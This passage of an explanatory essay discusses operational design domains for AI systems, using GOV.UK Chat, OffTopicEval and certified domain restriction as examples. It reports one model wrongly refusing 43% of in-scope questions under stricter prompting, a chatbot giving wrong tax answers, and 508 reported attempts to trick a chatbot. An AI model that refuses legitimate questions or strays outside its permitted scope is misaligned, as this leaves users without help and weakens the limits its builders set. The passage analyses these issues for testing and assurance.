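### A separate ODD for each use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes writing ODDs for these models anyway, one for each intended use. The security firm Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, and it appeared on arXiv in June 2026. Khlaaf objects that most audits test a system's general properties without considering where and how people will use it. A general model has so many applications that Khlaaf calls evaluating its safety this way "intractable". Khlaaf contrasts this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

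The proposed ODD has five categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use | Law, finance, human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including any human overseer | End users, data labellers, people whose data the model uses |
| Vector | The part of the system where a hazard arises | Sensors, training data, source code, user interface |
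| Protected characteristics | Groups that may suffer more of the harm | Race, age, disability, language |
| Assets | What an organisation could lose | Data, money, computing power |

Assessors look for hazards that arise when the categories interact. In one example, the application is human health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that the training data don't properly represent some groups, so a skin-cancer classifier may miss cancers on darker skin. Khlaaf rates this hazard as critical in severity and "probable" in frequency. Assessors then propose a remedy, rate the hazard again, and repeat until no unacceptable risk remains.

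This is closer to a checklist of hazards than to the ODD of a runway detector. Software can check whether an aircraft's pitch is within its limits, but "human health" has no such limits. Even counting only the main headings, a single application has about 6,400 combinations of the other four categories. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, so assessors have little basis for choosing which combinations to test first.

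The checklist is still useful because it requires assessors to name the application and the people it could harm. A team that filled in the skin-cancer entry would know to look for test images of darker skin. If it measured only average accuracy, it might never notice that those images were missing.

Mock and colleagues also conclude that developers can show a system to be trustworthy only for a specific application. No set of tests can show that a model "can do everything", and the same ability carries different risks in different applications. Software that recognises people could switch on a porch light or help drive a regional train. Goals such as accuracy, fairness and data protection can also conflict, and nobody can sensibly choose between them without knowing the application.

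### A task with an exact limit

Mock and colleagues illustrate an ODD for text with a small task. The model reads a description of someone spinning a coin, where each spin turns it over, and must say which side ends up on top. The ODD allows at most two spins. The task is easy for current models, but it is a good example because the limit is exact.

A description can start with heads or tails and contain zero, one or two spins, which makes six cases. Only the wording varies within a case. The correct answer follows from the starting side and the number of spins, so a program can write and label as many descriptions as the testers want. If the model correctly answers 299 randomly generated descriptions for each case, or 1,794 in total, the testers can be 95% confident for each case that the failure rate is below about 1% on descriptions worded in similar ways. Without a limit on the number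 of spins, there would be infinitely many cases.

A description of three spins makes sense and has a clear answer, but these tests give no assurance that the model will get it right. The model might have learned that the coin ends on the other side only if there is exactly one spin. That rule gives the correct answer in all six cases but the wrong one for three spins.

The designers have several options for the third spin:

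- They can extend the ODD, which adds two cases and 598 tests.
- They can have software split the description, give the model the first two spins, and use its answer as the starting side for the third.
- They can have the system decline to answer.

Splitting and declining both require the system to detect that there are three spins. But software that can count spins reliably makes the model unnecessary, because an odd number of spins always leaves the coin on the other side. The check is as hard as the task, as it was for a classifier that needed a precondition. A cruder check, such as a limit on length, would be easier to build but would reject long descriptions with only one spin.

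Most real limits are much vaguer than this one. GOV.UK Chat is supposed to explain tax guidance without giving tax advice, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a user is asking for an explanation or for advice.

### A narrow product on a general model

GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models. According to the official transparency record, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT* (October 2025), Anthropic supplies the model and general advice on using it. The Government Digital Service builds the product and decides what it may answer, but does not train the model.

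| | The narrow product | The open model |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows what people will ask? | The product's builder, from pilots and logs | Nobody fully, because each customer knows only its own users |
| Who can enforce a limit? | The builder, with software around the model | The developer, but only with rules that suit every use |
| Who validates it? | The builder, with experts in the subject | The developer, mostly with general benchmarks |

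The service applies its limits in stages. It starts with more than 700,000 pages of government content and keeps about 100,000, mainly by removing documents likely to contain personal data. Simple pattern checks reject any question that includes an email address, phone number or card number. A language model then sorts requests into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The system finds relevant passages and tells the model to base its answer only on them. It then checks the answer before showing it to the user.

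Domain experts can test these stages separately. For example, the team uses a set of questions labelled with the correct type to measure how often the sorting goes wrong. Anthropic could not easily have written those labels, because they depend on what the government is willing to say. But the team doesn't control the model's internal behaviour. It built the product so that it can switch to newer models, and it has to repeat the tests after each switch because results for one model may not hold for the next.

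Two pilots with more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions helped the team measure the chatbot's performance. According to the service's latest figures, the chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions, and 90% of its answers are accurate. If the 90% applies only to the questions it answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. The service is designed to give no answer rather than a misleading one, which is sensible for government guidance, but some people with legitimate questions get no help.

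A chatbot with a narrow scope can still give wrong answers. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, tested the chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports lower accuracy on tax questions than the official 90%, though on a much smaller sample. The chatbot wrongly said that no capital gains tax would arise if someone gave a house to their sister. It also told a person with a £33,000 pension that they did not need to give back their winter fuel payment, which is wrong if other income takes them above the £35,000 threshold.

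The pension question is well within scope, but the correct answer depends on something the input leaves out, as with the take-off system whose ODD omitted air temperature. The chatbot went on to suggest checking the threshold, but LITRG worries that people will stop reading after "No". A better test set would include questions with a missing fact and require the chatbot to ask for it before answering.

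### Whether the limit holds

Answering an off-topic question can be a failure even if the answer is correct. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a clinical research platform's assistant, which is meant to answer only questions about settings and documentation. Even a correct diagnosis could break regulations, so testers need to check that the assistant refuses to give one.

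The easiest way to set a limit is to write it into the model's instructions. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models instructions for 21 narrow jobs, such as helping a bank's customers, and then asking them unrelated exam questions. On average, models with openly available weights accepted about 92% of in-scope questions but refused only about 64% of off-topic ones. If 100 of every 1,000 requests were off topic, a model with that refusal rate would answer about 36 of them.

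The best commercial models did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.9% of the plain off-topic questions, GPT-5 98.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 95.1%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and older model, refused only 7.9%. Most models were much worse at refusing off-topic questions disguised as relevant. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date, but they vary so widely that a builder has to test the particular model it plans to use.

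The exam questions also leave out the hardest cases. A bank's chatbot should have little trouble recognising a biology question as off topic, but a question about whether to take out a loan is much closer to its job. Real users probably ask many more questions like the one about the loan.

Stricter limits can make a product less useful. Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the instructions after each request. With it, Llama 3.3 refused 98% of plain off-topic questions, up from 70%, and still accepted 98% of in-scope ones. But it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of in-scope questions, up from 3%. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which proposes a separate gate for off-topic requests, warns that wrong refusals may affect some groups of users more than others. An average refusal rate would not show these differences between groups.

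During the pilots of GOV.UK Chat, people made 508 attempts to trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, and the service reports that its safeguards stopped them all. This is encouraging, but the count would exclude any successful attempt that nobody noticed, and future attackers may try harder. According to the service's own record, no one can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

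#### A limit on answers instead of questions

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, found a way to prove a limit that holds whatever the user types. They add a small guide model, which they train only on text from the permitted domain. The general model writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the system releases it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

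L is the probability that the general model gives this answer to this prompt, and G is the probability that the guide would write it. N is the answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words), and k sets how strict the check is. If an answer fails, the general model can try again, up to T attempts in total, and then the system declines. The probability that the system gives the answer y is therefore at most

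T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The prompt does not appear in this limit, because the guide never sees it.

For example, for a 20-token answer with k = 5 and one attempt, 2^(kN) is about 10^30. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 0.001, then G is 10^−60 and the system will produce that answer at most about once in 10^30 tries. If it gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 0.1, then G is 10^−20 and the limit is far above one, so it doesn't restrict the answer.

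Obtaining the proof lowered the model's score on a medical question benchmark. The unrestricted model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% when Emde and colleagues required a limit of 10^−5 for every off-topic answer in their test collection, and to 47.7% at 10^−10.

Each of these limits applies to one exact answer. An off-topic answer can be worded in a vast number of ways, and the probabilities add up, as the rates of rare traffic situations do. Emde and colleagues say that calculating the total is impractical, so they check a finite sample of off-topic answers. The guide can also accept a reply that suits the domain but not the question. For example, "once a year" is a reasonable answer from a tax chatbot about tax returns, but bad advice for someone who asks how often to shower.

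### What remains for the open model

The case for using ODDs is strong when an organisation builds a product for one job, because it can say what the product is for, test whether the product refuses everything else, and hire people who know the correct answers. Emde and colleagues argue that validating a model without a restricted domain is "challenging, if not impossible".

Many people want a general assistant because it isn't limited to particular uses, so it would lose much of its value if its developer made it refuse every use that nobody had validated. The developer can still treat common uses, such as programming or translation, as separate applications and test each one with the help of experts.

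For everything else, the developer could review a random sample of real conversations. This would estimate the failure rate for the current mix of requests without an ODD, but the mix will change as people find new uses. The reviewers would also need to recognise mistakes in any subject a user might raise, and someone without medical training may not notice a wrong dose.
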